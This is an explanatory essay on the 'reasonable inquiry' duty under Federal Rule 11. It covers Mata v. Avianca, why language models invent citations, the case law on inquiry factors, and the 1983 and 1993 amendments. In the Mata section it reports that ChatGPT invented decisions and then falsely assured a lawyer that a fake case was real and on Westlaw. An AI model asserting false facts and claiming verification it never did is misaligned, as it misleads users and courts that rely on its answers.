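# What reasonable inquiry should mean when claims come from a generative model

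## What Rule 11 requires and how fabricated cases reached the courts

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts, anyone who signs or presents a court paper certifies that its claims rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If the inquiry fell short, the judge may impose a sanction, such as a fine, payment of the opponent's legal fees or referral to a lawyers' disciplinary body. The rule's wording dates mainly from amendments made in 1983 and 1993.

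Until recently, a lawyer who cited a case had almost always found it in a library or database, so the case existed even if the lawyer misread it. That changed after late 2022, when generative models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text in response to a request, became available to the public. These models can draft a legal argument with citations in seconds, but some of the citations may be to decisions that no court issued. The first such episode in the federal courts to draw wide attention led to Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit in New York against an airline.

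### What the signature certifies

At least one lawyer of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, according to the text of the rule in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. A self-represented litigant, a party without a lawyer, signs personally. The signature is not normally an oath, and the signer vouches for the contents only to the best of his or her "knowledge, information, and belief", formed after the reasonable inquiry. The signer certifies four things:

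1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing someone, causing delay or running up the cost of the case.
2. Existing law supports the legal contentions, or else a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law does.
3. The factual contentions have evidence behind them or, where the paper specifically says so, will probably have it after further investigation.
4. Denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence or, again where the paper says so, on reasonable belief or a lack of information.

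Citations to cases come under the second item, in which the signer certifies that the law supports the *contention*. None of the four items mentions whether the cited authorities are real, so a brief could in principle satisfy the second item while citing an invented case for a proposition that is good law. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a one-page letter from a federal magistrate judge in Florida to the committee that drafts the rules, notes that some judges see a gap here and proposes a fifth certification, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited".

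The second item also leaves much room for error. Castel summarized the precedents that bind New York's federal courts as allowing a lawyer to be wrong about the law, or to make an argument that is unlikely to succeed, without breaking the rule. A contention becomes frivolous when it has no chance of success and there is no reasonable argument for changing the law in its favor.

### Two routes to a sanction

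An opponent who moves for sanctions must first serve the motion on the signer and wait 21 days before filing it. During this safe harbor, the signer can avoid the penalty by withdrawing or correcting the paper. If the signer does neither, the court applies an objective standard based on what a reasonable person in the signer's position would have done, so sincere belief in the paper is no defense.

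A judge can also act without a motion by issuing a show-cause order, which describes particular conduct and directs the signer to explain why it did not violate the rule. Because this route has no safe harbor, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires a finding of subjective bad faith, which depends on what the signer knew or intended. Castel added, citing an earlier Second Circuit decision, that restraint is also warranted because the judge may be acting as accuser, fact finder and sentencer at once. In New York, a lawyer who carelessly files an invented case without suspecting it is fake could therefore be sanctioned on an opponent's motion but not on the court's own order.

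Whatever the route, the sanction may go no further than needed to deter the signer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. The 1993 committee note, the drafters' official explanation of that year's amendment, lists possible sanctions, including striking the paper, a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine payable to the court and a disciplinary referral. Under Rule 11, a judge can order payment of the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent moved for sanctions. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a law firm shares responsibility for what its lawyers file.

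Rule 11 does not cover discovery papers, the requests and responses parties use to exchange evidence before trial. Those fall under a separate certification in Rule 26(g). Courts can also punish abuse under their inherent power and under 28 U.S.C. section 1927, which applies to lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously".

### How a model produces a false citation

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text given what precedes it. Citations are easy to imitate this way because they follow a fixed pattern: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated title for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations can fill each slot plausibly. Unless the software around the model looks the citation up, nothing checks it against a record of real decisions. Invented citations like these are usually called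 hallucinations. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) is a sanctions order from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It cites an explanation by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and traces the tendency to hallucinate to the way developers train and build the models.

One of the fabricated cases in *Mata* shows how closely they can resemble real ones. ChatGPT invented a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339. The series and volume are real, but the citation leads to a different case from a different court, and the docket number belongs to yet another case. The three judges named on the panel are also real. One of them, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth Circuit, which might have seemed suspicious, but Elrod pointed out that he sometimes sits on the Eleventh.

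A fabricated authority is a case that does not exist. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the brief cites it for. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, a law review article on amending Rule 11, found both in recent filings, along with citations to overruled cases and invented quotations attributed to real ones. Unsupported citations are much older than AI. Castel mentioned a lawyer whom the Second Circuit admonished in 2013 for using ellipses to misstate what a court had held.

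The two faults take different amounts of work to find. Typing a citation into a free database will usually expose an invented case within a minute. An invented quotation attributed to a real case passes that test, so someone has to search the decision for the words. Catching a citation that doesn't support the claim it is cited for means reading enough of the decision to know what it held. In *Fletcher* the judges listed 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real cases, and five other serious misstatements. The brief said one decision had reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. Elrod observed that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognize than an invented case.

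### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline moved the case from state to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to respond that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the limit. By his own account, Schwartz had only practiced in state court, and he was not admitted to this federal one. So Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years at the firm of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, appeared as the lawyer of record while Schwartz did the work.

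The firm's one research service gave it limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy tolled the limitations period, and it produced a general argument that cited no cases. His later requests included the phrases "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. In all the prompts that Castel reproduced, Schwartz took the conclusion for granted and asked for support, without asking whether the law favored Mata.

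LoDuca signed the resulting opposition under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. Schwartz had only the excerpts. He searched for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, but his testimony left unclear whether he did so before the March filing or only before a later one.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of those. They added that the few they had found did not support the points Mata's side cited them for. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, then ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca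 swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted. He attached copies or excerpts of eight decisions, which he attributed to an unnamed "online database", and said he could not find the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*.

Reading the attached decisions would have shown that something was wrong. *Varghese* begins as a wrongful-death claim over a man named George Varghese, becomes a claim by an Anish Varghese who was denied boarding by an airline, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another attached decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent.

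Castel issued a show-cause order on May 4, and on May 25 Schwartz first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he had asked the model whether *Varghese* was a real case. The model answered that it was, and that it could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. Schwartz presented this exchange in May as evidence that the model had misled him, but in June as the moment that confirmed his suspicions. On either account, asking the model was not verification, which means comparing a claim with the source it rests on. Schwartz had also written that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but under questioning on June 8 he conceded that he had done no other research.

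Later sources disagree about how many cases were fake. Elrod gives seven and Rodriguez gives nine, the number Castel ordered LoDuca to produce. The lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had invented six of those nine: *Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*. *Zicherman* could count as a seventh because its citation was false, although the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996. Schwartz testified that he had authenticated two of the cases ChatGPT gave him.

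In his ruling of June 22, 2023, Castel found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. But he held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", and that citing one is not a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. He also held that the duty had not ended on March 1, because Rule 11 covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing it. A lawyer who leaves a false statement uncorrected while the motion is pending is still advocating it.

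Because the court had begun the sanctions proceeding on its own, Castel could impose sanctions only if he found bad faith, and he did so separately for each man. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry. Castel reasoned that an inadequate inquiry might have been merely unreasonable, but that making none supported a finding of bad faith. Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist, and had avoided confirming it. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would only have been objectively unreasonable. He also said that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's reply or his own April orders.

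Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge named as an author in the fake opinions. He awarded Avianca no fees because it had not asked for them, and he ordered no training because the firm had already arranged some. He declined to use section 1927 because delay was not the harm, and he named the court's inherent power as an alternative basis for the sanctions.

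### How much checking is reasonable

In *Mata*, one lawyer had checked nothing and the other had ignored a check that failed, so Castel never had to decide how much checking would have been enough. If Schwartz had looked up every citation, dropped the ones he could not find and filed the rest unread, the brief would still have been poor. Castel remarked in a footnote that only one of the real authorities in the brief fully supported the point for which it was cited, and one other did so in part. But he based the sanctions on the fake opinions, and the footnote does not settle whether citing real cases without reading them would have met the standard.

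People disagree about how much checking "reasonable" requires when a generative model supplied the claims. Some think the existing duty already covers these claims and means reading every cited source, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. Others want a stricter rule specific to generated claims. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has adopted one that takes effect in 2027 and requires filers to certify that a human verified every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A third view is that the amount of checking should vary with the tool, the task and what is at stake if the claim is wrong. A fourth is that courts and the companies that make the tools should share the burden with signers.

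## How courts decide whether an inquiry was reasonable

By 2023, when Castel ruled in *Mata*, federal judges had spent forty years working out how much checking Rule 11 requires. None of the cases below involved a generative model, but many raised a similar problem because a signer had taken claims from a client, a newspaper or another lawyer without looking into them.

The signer must take at least some action. In *Solomon v. Riverview Finance Co.*, a 1987 bankruptcy case, the court required "some affirmative conduct on the part of the attorney". It looked for visible steps, such as getting information from the client and corroborating it. LoDuca, the signer in *Mata*, would have failed that test.

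### The factors

Beyond that minimum, the amount of checking depends on the circumstances. The 1983 committee note named four that may matter:

- how much time the signer had to investigate
- whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts
- whether the paper took a plausible view of the law
- whether the signer depended on another lawyer, such as one who had passed the case on

Appeals courts then lengthened the list. In *Brown v. Federation of State Medical Boards* (Flaum, 1987), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, added the complexity of the facts, the lawyer's ability to investigate before filing, and whether discovery would help bring out the facts.

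Two months later the Fifth Circuit decided a job-discrimination case en banc (with the full court rather than the usual panel of three) because its earlier decisions on Rule 11 were inconsistent. Johnson (1988), in *Thomas v. Capital Security Services*, listed separate factors for inquiry into the facts and inquiry into the law. The list for facts is nearly the same as Flaum's. The four factors for law are the time available to prepare the paper, the plausibility of its legal view, the complexity of the issues, and whether the signer is a self-represented litigant. The Fifth Circuit (1993) still used the list for facts five years later.

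Judges don't add up these factors. Neither court gave them weights, and a judge may consider others. The Seventh Circuit said more simply in *Lebovitz v. Miller* that how far a signer must look depends on the time available and the probability that looking further would turn up something important. The signer need not be certain. None of the lists includes the harm a false claim could do, although a judge could count it among "the circumstances".

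### Why courts excuse less on law than on fact

Other people often hold the facts a lawyer needs, as in the Seventh Circuit's *Laura Kraemer v. Grant County* (1990). Kraemer's fiancé died in an accident at work in May 1986. She told a lawyer, Mark Lawton, that her fiancé's parents had then emptied the house the couple rented, and that the county sheriff had conspired with them to evict her. Her federal civil-rights claim depended on the sheriff's involvement, because without it no public official had wronged her.

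Lawton asked Kraemer for a detailed written account and hired a private investigator at his own expense. The people he planned to sue were hostile. The investigator got a statement from one relative about the removal of the property, but otherwise could neither confirm nor discredit Kraemer's story. Lawton sued anyway, and lost because he could not prove the sheriff's involvement. The trial judge ordered him to pay $3,000 toward the parents' legal bill of about $8,000.

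The Seventh Circuit reversed that order. Conspirators rarely admit what they did before they are sued, so Lawton could either tell his client to give up or file the case and use discovery. Discovery did produce telephone records, including a 22-minute call between the sheriff and the parents early on the morning he told Kraemer they had acted within their rights. The judges said that Lawton's need for discovery to find this evidence was relevant to whether he was right to file, although the evidence itself was not.

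The lawyer in *Brown* had no such excuse. Samuel Brown, a doctor, had tried to pass state licensing exams thirteen times and suspected the testing organizations of manipulating the results. David Neely, the third lawyer to represent Brown in the suit, filed a new complaint with nine claims. The age-discrimination claims failed partly because Brown had not first complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Several constitutional claims failed because the organizations were not state bodies and only supplied a service to the state boards. Neely could have discovered both problems without the other side's help. The appeals court agreed that he had violated Rule 11, but it sent the award of over $30,000 back to the trial judge because the judge had not explained the amount specifically enough.

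Statutes and decisions are public, lawyers are trained to read them, and no hostile witness can withhold them. In *Gutierrez v. City of Hialeah* (1990), the Southern District of Florida treated an inquiry into law as unreasonable if basic research tools would have turned up the law the lawyer had missed. Lawyers also can't easily excuse such an omission by saying afterwards that they hoped to change the law. In *Hussey Copper, Ltd. v. Oxford Financial Group*, the lawyers had sued in federal court despite an established precedent on jurisdiction, and the judge rejected that explanation because they had dropped the case instead of arguing for a change.

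This strictness concerns the research more than the conclusion: a lawyer who has read the cases may still take a weak position.

It is less clear that judges are harder on legal mistakes than on factual ones in practice. *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (Kassin, 1985), a survey of judges for the federal courts' research agency, found some support for the idea, but the judges tended to rate a lawyer's whole inquiry as adequate or inadequate, without distinguishing between law and fact.

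Most of the excuses for getting facts wrong don't apply to a case citation, because it is part of a legal argument. A lawyer can find the decision without relying on the client or on discovery. Shortage of time could still matter, but more for reading a long list of cases than for confirming that they exist.

### Whether Rule 11 covers each citation

Even if the research was careless, a judge has to decide whether Rule 11 applies only when the carelessness made the claim as a whole defective, or also when it made any statement about the law defective. Two influential decisions from the 1980s are relevant to this question.

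In *Eastway Construction v. City of New York* (1985), a contractor shut out of city-backed redevelopment projects brought antitrust and civil-rights claims. The Second Circuit held that a judge must impose sanctions if a competent lawyer could not have formed a reasonable belief that the filing was valid. This was an early ruling that sincerity is no defense. But the court also required it to be "patently clear" that the claim had no chance of success, so a lawyer who supported a respectable claim with a badly chosen case would not be sanctioned under this test.

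In *Golden Eagle Distributing v. Burroughs*, the trial judge, William Schwarzer, sanctioned the lawyers for Burroughs, a computer maker that a customer had sued, even though their argument was defensible. He sanctioned them for presenting an extension of the law as if courts had already adopted it, and for leaving out decisions that went against them. Schwarzer (1985) wrote in *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11* that the amended rule imposed "much more specific and extensive obligations" than the old one.

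The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the sanctions in 1986. It interpreted the rule as a test of whether the paper was frivolous, and found no separate duty to label each argument correctly or to cite opposing cases. The line between applying a precedent and extending it is often unclear, and the judges did not want sanctions to depend on it. They also feared that courts would have to grade the accuracy of every brief and that the parties would fight over the grades. Rules of professional conduct already require lawyers to be candid about the law. Judge John Noonan and several colleagues dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case.

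*Eastway* therefore made the test stricter about what a lawyer believed, while *Golden Eagle* limited what the test applies to. If courts follow *Golden Eagle* closely, an unsupported citation in an otherwise tenable argument does not by itself violate Rule 11. Barksdale's proposed fifth certification is meant to close much the same gap. But the lawyers in *Golden Eagle* had characterized real decisions, which the judge and the opponent could look up and argue about. The Ninth Circuit's worry about close calls has much less force when an authority is fabricated, because there is no decision to argue about.

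### When a signer may rely on someone else

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a paper has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check it. The trial judge had sanctioned both a lawyer who signed papers making a claim with no basis in fact and his firm. The Court held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed sanctions only against the signer. The 1993 amendment made firms answerable too but did not relieve the signer.

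A lawyer who cannot delegate the duty of inquiry may still use information from other people. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare*, a Third Circuit decision, Greenberg (1994) gave the example of an accident case, in which the lawyer has to rely on witnesses because nobody can stage the accident again. The time available also matters, so a lawyer whose client arrives the day before a filing deadline may investigate less before filing than one who has months.

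*Garr* was about a copied complaint. On November 4, 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insiders at U.S. Healthcare had sold stock shortly before its price fell 17%. James Malone, a securities lawyer, collected news stories, financial data and the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The same day, he filed a class action, a suit on behalf of a group of shareholders, accusing the company of issuing false statements that had inflated the share price.

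Arnold Levin, a Philadelphia lawyer who thought highly of Malone's firm, read the article and Malone's complaint. So did Harris Sklar, who had a client with shares in the company. On November 6 Levin and Sklar filed the same complaint for that client and his wife, changing only the plaintiffs' names and the number of shares.

The trial judge found Malone's research on the company reasonable, but Malone still had to pay $24,697.50 for failing to check whether his client was fit to represent the other shareholders. The client had not seen the complaint before Malone filed it. When he read it, he asked Malone to withdraw it, partly because the client's son did substantial business with U.S. Healthcare. Levin and Sklar each had to pay $1,428, and they appealed.

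The Third Circuit upheld both penalties. Levin and Sklar had faced no deadline. They could have asked Malone for his materials, driven to his office in the suburbs or obtained the same public documents themselves. They had also relied on him for the entire case, which accused the company of making false statements in SEC filings that neither lawyer claimed to have read. Greenberg answered the objection that repeating adequate research would have been pointless by saying that a second lawyer might read the same material and conclude there was no case.

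Patent cases similarly distinguish between relying on someone else's information and relying on their judgment about it. A patent owner suing for infringement has to show that a product matches the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention. In *Judin v. United States* (1997), an inventor sued over bar-code readers he had seen from a distance in post offices. Neither he nor his lawyer had tried to get one to examine. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, found that this violated the trial court's equivalent rule and criticized the lawyer for deferring blindly to the client.

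In *Q-Pharma v. Andrew Jergens* (2004), by contrast, the patent owner's lawyers had bought the skin lotion they suspected of infringing, read its label and advertising, and compared these with the patent, but had not tested the lotion in a laboratory. The Federal Circuit accepted that as enough, so a signer who made the comparison personally could rely on the manufacturer's description of its product.

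### An hour of telephone calls

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) is unusually useful for judging how much checking is reasonable, because the trial judge had someone do the checking and recorded how long it took.

Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, called seeds, such as a misspelled name, two swapped digits in an address or a made-up business. If a seed turned up in a rival's directory, the company took it as evidence of copying. On October 31, 1986, it sued Chromatic, a one-man company in a California garage, and asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant in an emergency before a full hearing. In sworn statements, Business Guides said that ten of its seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory. It listed the ten entries but did not say what was wrong with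 each one.

Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk called the company's law firm, Finley Kumble, to ask for details about the ten entries. The firm asked Michael Lambe, the company's director of research, apparently the first time it had sought these details from its client. The firm then withdrew the accusation for three of the entries. The judge found this suspicious, so the clerk spent an hour calling the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no errors.

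Lambe did not know about the calls. On the morning of the hearing he signed a new statement about the seven remaining entries, after crossing out a fourth seed that he had found to be correct. Five of the six entries he still swore to were false accusations.

At two hearings on sanctions, the company and its lawyers called the errors a coincidence. They later found the cause. The company normally planted its seeds before publication, but for this list a sales representative, Victoria Burdick, had looked for accidental errors afterwards. She compared the printed directory with the businesses' questionnaires and recorded every difference as a seed. But some businesses had made mistakes on their questionnaires, and proofreaders had corrected these before printing. Burdick's "errors" were often these corrections, which a careful competitor would also have printed.

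The tenth entry was for a business that did not exist, but it was not evidence of copying either. Chromatic said that Business Guides had mailed it a questionnaire for the fictitious company, hoping Chromatic would print the listing. Business Guides did not deny this, and the judge took its silence as an admission, which left the suit with no factual basis.

Burdick had done some checking, but only against the company's own paperwork, which she assumed was accurate. To verify the accusations, she would have had to call the businesses. The clerk's hour works out at six minutes per entry, and a sample would have been enough. Because nine of the ten accusations were wrong, any two calls would have exposed at least one mistake. The judge dismissed the case permanently and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66 for Chromatic's legal fees and out-of-pocket costs. He refused to add compensation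 for Chromatic's other losses because he doubted that Rule 11 allowed it.

Business Guides argued that a client who has a lawyer should face sanctions only for subjective bad faith. The Supreme Court rejected this five to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the rule applied one standard to every signer, and that the drafters had deliberately removed the old subjective test in 1983. The client is also often better placed than the lawyer to check the facts, as Business Guides was. O'Connor thought it would be strange to hold self-represented litigants to an objective standard while excusing a company with lawyers. What counts as reasonable may differ between a client and a lawyer, especially on legal questions, but an honest belief does not replace the inquiry. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, thought that a client who hires a lawyer has delegated responsibility for the inquiry.

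The trial judge was at first more lenient with the law firm, Finley Kumble. An experienced corporate client had told the firm that the matter was urgent, so the judge did not blame it for relying on the client's facts in the original application. But after a few minutes' work by Lambe showed that three of the ten accusations were false, the firm had reason to doubt the rest. The judge found that the firm and its client had both violated the rule by not investigating the other seven. The firm paid no sanction under that ruling because it had dissolved and bankruptcy law had halted proceedings against it.

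### What remains for the judge

A judge must assess an inquiry by what was reasonable when the signer presented the paper. But appeals judges have disagreed about whether a poor inquiry is a violation if the paper turns out to be sound.

Greenberg held in *Garr* that lawyers can be sanctioned for filing a paper without reasonable inquiry even if it proves sound, and quoted another court's remark that "a shot in the dark is a sanctionable event". Otherwise, lawyers could file without checking and hope their claims held up. Judge Jane Roth disagreed. She took the complaint to be sound because Levin and Sklar had filed the same text as Malone, and the trial judge had let another copy of it stand. She thought most papers filed without reasonable inquiry would prove unsound, so punishing only those would deter lawyers nearly as well, without drawing courts into disputes about how sound papers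 had been prepared. U.S. Healthcare had filed a sanctions motion of more than 100 pages on the same day as the copied complaint, and Roth expected the majority's rule to encourage more such motions.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, first asks whether the claims were objectively frivolous. If they were, it then asks whether a reasonable inquiry would have revealed that. If a lawyer files a generated brief unread and every citation turns out to be real and accurate, the lawyer has still violated Rule 11 under the reasoning in *Garr*. But a judge applying the Eleventh Circuit's test would never ask what the lawyer had checked.

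Trial judges also have wide discretion in applying the factors. Since *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), appeals courts have reviewed Rule 11 rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two judges could reach different results on similar facts and an appeals court could uphold both.

In 1985, Kassin measured how much judges differed by having 292 federal trial judges each read a summary of one of ten real disputes over Rule 11. Between 20 and 36 judges answered on each case. In a trademark case, 35 of 36 saw a violation. But the 32 judges who read about a deputy sheriff who had sued over being dismissed without a hearing split almost evenly: 12 saw a willful violation, 9 saw a violation that was not willful, and 11 saw none. Part of the difference came from the judges themselves. Of those who had imposed sanctions at least twice in the past year, 58% would have awarded legal fees in the case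 they read, compared with 41% of the others.

Many judges were not applying the objective standard either. Of the 76 who saw a violation but did not think it willful, 26 would have imposed no sanction, although the rule then required one. The survey came two years after the 1983 amendment and before most of the decisions described here, so judges may agree more now.

Courts have less precedent to work from for generated text. Greaves (2026) argues in *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry* that there is no legal consensus on what "reasonable" means for AI, and Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11 to clarify the term.

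## The 1983 and 1993 amendments and the dispute over deterrence

For its first 45 years, Rule 11 did not mention an inquiry, and judges rarely enforced it. In 1983 its drafters rewrote it to require lawyers to investigate and judges to punish those who had not. Ten years later they softened the punishment, over Justice Antonin Scalia's objection. Between the two amendments, much of the argument was about whether the threat of sanctions had kept baseless papers out of court, and whether it had also kept out good ones.

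### From good faith to reasonable inquiry

Under the 1938 version, a lawyer's signature certified that the lawyer had read the pleading, believed there was "good ground to support it" and was not filing it to cause delay. *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) reprints the full text. A judge could strike a pleading signed "with intent to defeat the purpose of this rule", and could discipline the lawyer for a "wilful" violation. Read literally, the rule let lawyers take a client's story on trust, as long as they read the pleading and believed it.

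Lawyers had little reason to fear sanctions. Kassin cites a review of the years 1938 to 1976 that found only 19 reported cases with a Rule 11 motion. Judges found violations in 11 of them and sanctioned lawyers in three. One court made the lawyers pay the other side's expenses. Another disbarred a lawyer, but the decision was overturned on review. The third indexed the lawyer's name so that it could look it up if he misbehaved again. Reported cases leave out unpublished orders, so the real total was probably higher.

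Kassin blamed both the rule's wording and the judges. Courts disagreed about how far a lawyer had to investigate before signing. Striking a pleading hurt the client for the lawyer's fault, and to find wilfulness, judges had to work out what the lawyer had been thinking. Judges also seemed to dislike penalizing lawyers under any rule. Relatively few courts had used section 1927, though Congress first enacted it in 1813.

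The amendment that took effect on August 1, 1983 added the words "reasonable inquiry" and applied them to both facts and law. The rule did not allow what Kassin called a "pure heart, empty head" excuse. A judge who found a violation now had to impose a sanction, and the text suggested an award of the opponent's legal fees. The committee's aim, according to its note, was "to reduce the reluctance of courts to impose sanctions" (quoted in Roddy and Webb, *Practice and Procedure under Amended Rule 11 of the Federal Rules*, 1986).

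In less than two years, judges published at least 159 opinions on sanctions under the new rule and awarded fees in 65 of those cases. Kritzer and Zemans (1993), in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, count 379 reported cases with sanctions between 1983 and 1989. They also note that nobody had checked beforehand whether there were many frivolous cases. This made it hard to tell later whether the number had fallen.

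### The quarrel over the 1983 rule

In US courts each side normally pays its own lawyer, win or lose. A lawyer can file a baseless complaint in an afternoon, and the defendant can spend thousands of dollars getting it dismissed. Supporters of the 1983 rule wanted the lawyer to bear that cost, because the least expensive way to avoid it was for the lawyer to check the complaint before filing. The same reasoning favored mandatory sanctions, since a lawyer who expects to be excused has less reason to check.

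The Supreme Court took much the same view in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990). The law firm Cooter & Gell had accused a clothing company of having an exclusive retailer for its suits in every major US city. The firm's only research was phone calls to shops in four eastern cities. It dropped the case after the company asked for sanctions, and later argued that doing so had ended the court's power to punish it.

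Justice O'Connor disagreed. She wrote that the rule's central purpose was to deter baseless filings, and that a baseless complaint has already burdened the court and the defendant by the time the plaintiff withdraws it. If lawyers could erase the violation by dropping the case, they would have no incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. The firm and its client had to pay more than $32,000 between them.

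Critics replied that the rule was generating disputes of its own, which they called satellite litigation. Fee awards gave lawyers a reason to seek sanctions, and a lawyer could also threaten sanctions to press for a settlement. As early as December 1983, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a defendant for filing an improper Rule 11 motion. Hess found 110 requests for Rule 11 sanctions among the 6,841 civil cases filed in the federal court around Spokane, Washington, from August 1983 to the end of 1990. Many of these requests challenged the other side's motions, most often motions for sanctions.

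The most serious criticism was that the rule discouraged legitimate civil rights suits. Civil rights plaintiffs often need evidence that only the defendant has, as Kraemer did when she accused the sheriff of conspiring to evict her, and they often ask courts to extend the law. One order to pay a large defendant's legal bill could ruin a lawyer in a small practice, and colleagues who heard about it might turn away similar clients. Between 1983 and 1985, civil rights suits made up less than 8% of federal filings but more than 22% of reported Rule 11 cases.

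Several law professors made this charge. Georgene Vairo analyzed the reported decisions. Carl Tobias, in a line that Hess quotes, called the 1983 change "the most controversial revision in the Federal Rules' half-century history". Melissa Nelken, who also surveyed judges and lawyers in northern California, was especially worried about fee awards. If judges used sanctions to compensate the opponent, the amount would depend on what the opponent had spent, which could be far more than deterrence required. Kassin's results partly support her concern. Most of the judges in his study thought the rule was mainly for deterrence, but those who thought it was for compensation were the most likely to award fees.

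### What researchers found in the courts

As Kassin described the 1983 plan, judges would enforce a stricter standard and lawyers would then take more care. His study covered only what judges did. The judges disagreed about what counted as a violation and often excused lawyers who had meant well. They were also poor at predicting how their colleagues would rule, and usually underestimated how often those colleagues would grant sanctions. If judges could not predict one another's rulings, a lawyer deciding how much research to do had little chance of predicting them.

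In 1989 a task force of the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, published a report edited by Stephen Burbank, another law professor. The researchers examined every Rule 11 question that the circuit's trial judges had decided in the year beginning July 1, 1987, and surveyed judges and lawyers. They did not rely on published opinions, which had biased many earlier counts. They found that judges sanctioned about 47% of the civil rights plaintiffs whose conduct they ruled on, compared with about 8% of plaintiffs in other cases. The gap is large, but it comes from a small number of rulings in one circuit.

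*FJC Directions* (1991) describes a much larger study of court files by the Federal Judicial Center, the agency for which Kassin did his research. By 1991 the Center's director was William Schwarzer, whose sanctions the Ninth Circuit had reversed in *Golden Eagle*. Three Center researchers, Elizabeth Wiggins, Thomas Willging and Donna Stienstra, searched the dockets of 55,328 recent civil cases in five federal districts and found Rule 11 motions or orders in 980. Allowing for cases still in progress, they estimated that the rule would come up in 2% to 3% of all cases.

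Judges imposed sanctions in 20% to 31% of their rulings, depending on the district. They usually ordered a payment to the opponent. The median payment was between $1,000 and $3,776, although one award reached $50,000. Fines payable to the court were rare.

The files also showed that published opinions could be misleading. The five districts published only 66 Rule 11 opinions from 1983 through 1989, and two districts accounted for 38% of the Rule 11 opinions published nationwide. The 22% figure for civil rights cases and Vairo's analysis both relied on reported cases, so neither reliably shows what most judges were doing.

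The critics had reason to say that judges imposed sanctions unevenly. One Arizona judge imposed them in none of the rulings the researchers counted, and another did so in 57%. Judges also sanctioned the plaintiff's side more often, in 27% to 36% of rulings about that side, compared with 5% to 23% for the defendant's. These figures do not show whether plaintiffs deserved sanctions more often.

The civil rights results were more reassuring than the task force's. Rule 11 came up more often in civil rights cases than in contract cases in all five districts. But when a civil rights plaintiff had a lawyer, judges imposed sanctions in only 7% to 26% of rulings, a lower rate in every district than for all other litigants and cases.

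Willging also read the file of every civil rights case in the sample that led to sanctions. By far the most common reason was poor legal research. In one Texas case, a divorced woman wanted to move her children to another county, and her ex-husband, a state legislator, invoked a law that gave legislators an almost automatic postponement. She challenged the law in federal court, where the judge ordered sanctions of $1,500 because her side had missed a Fifth Circuit decision that required her to finish with the state courts first. Willging concluded that no judge in the sample had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had ignored or not known about the precedents against them.

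This is one reader's opinion, although he published summaries so that others could check it. It also can't settle whether the rule discouraged good claims, because there is no case file for a suit that a lawyer was too frightened to bring.

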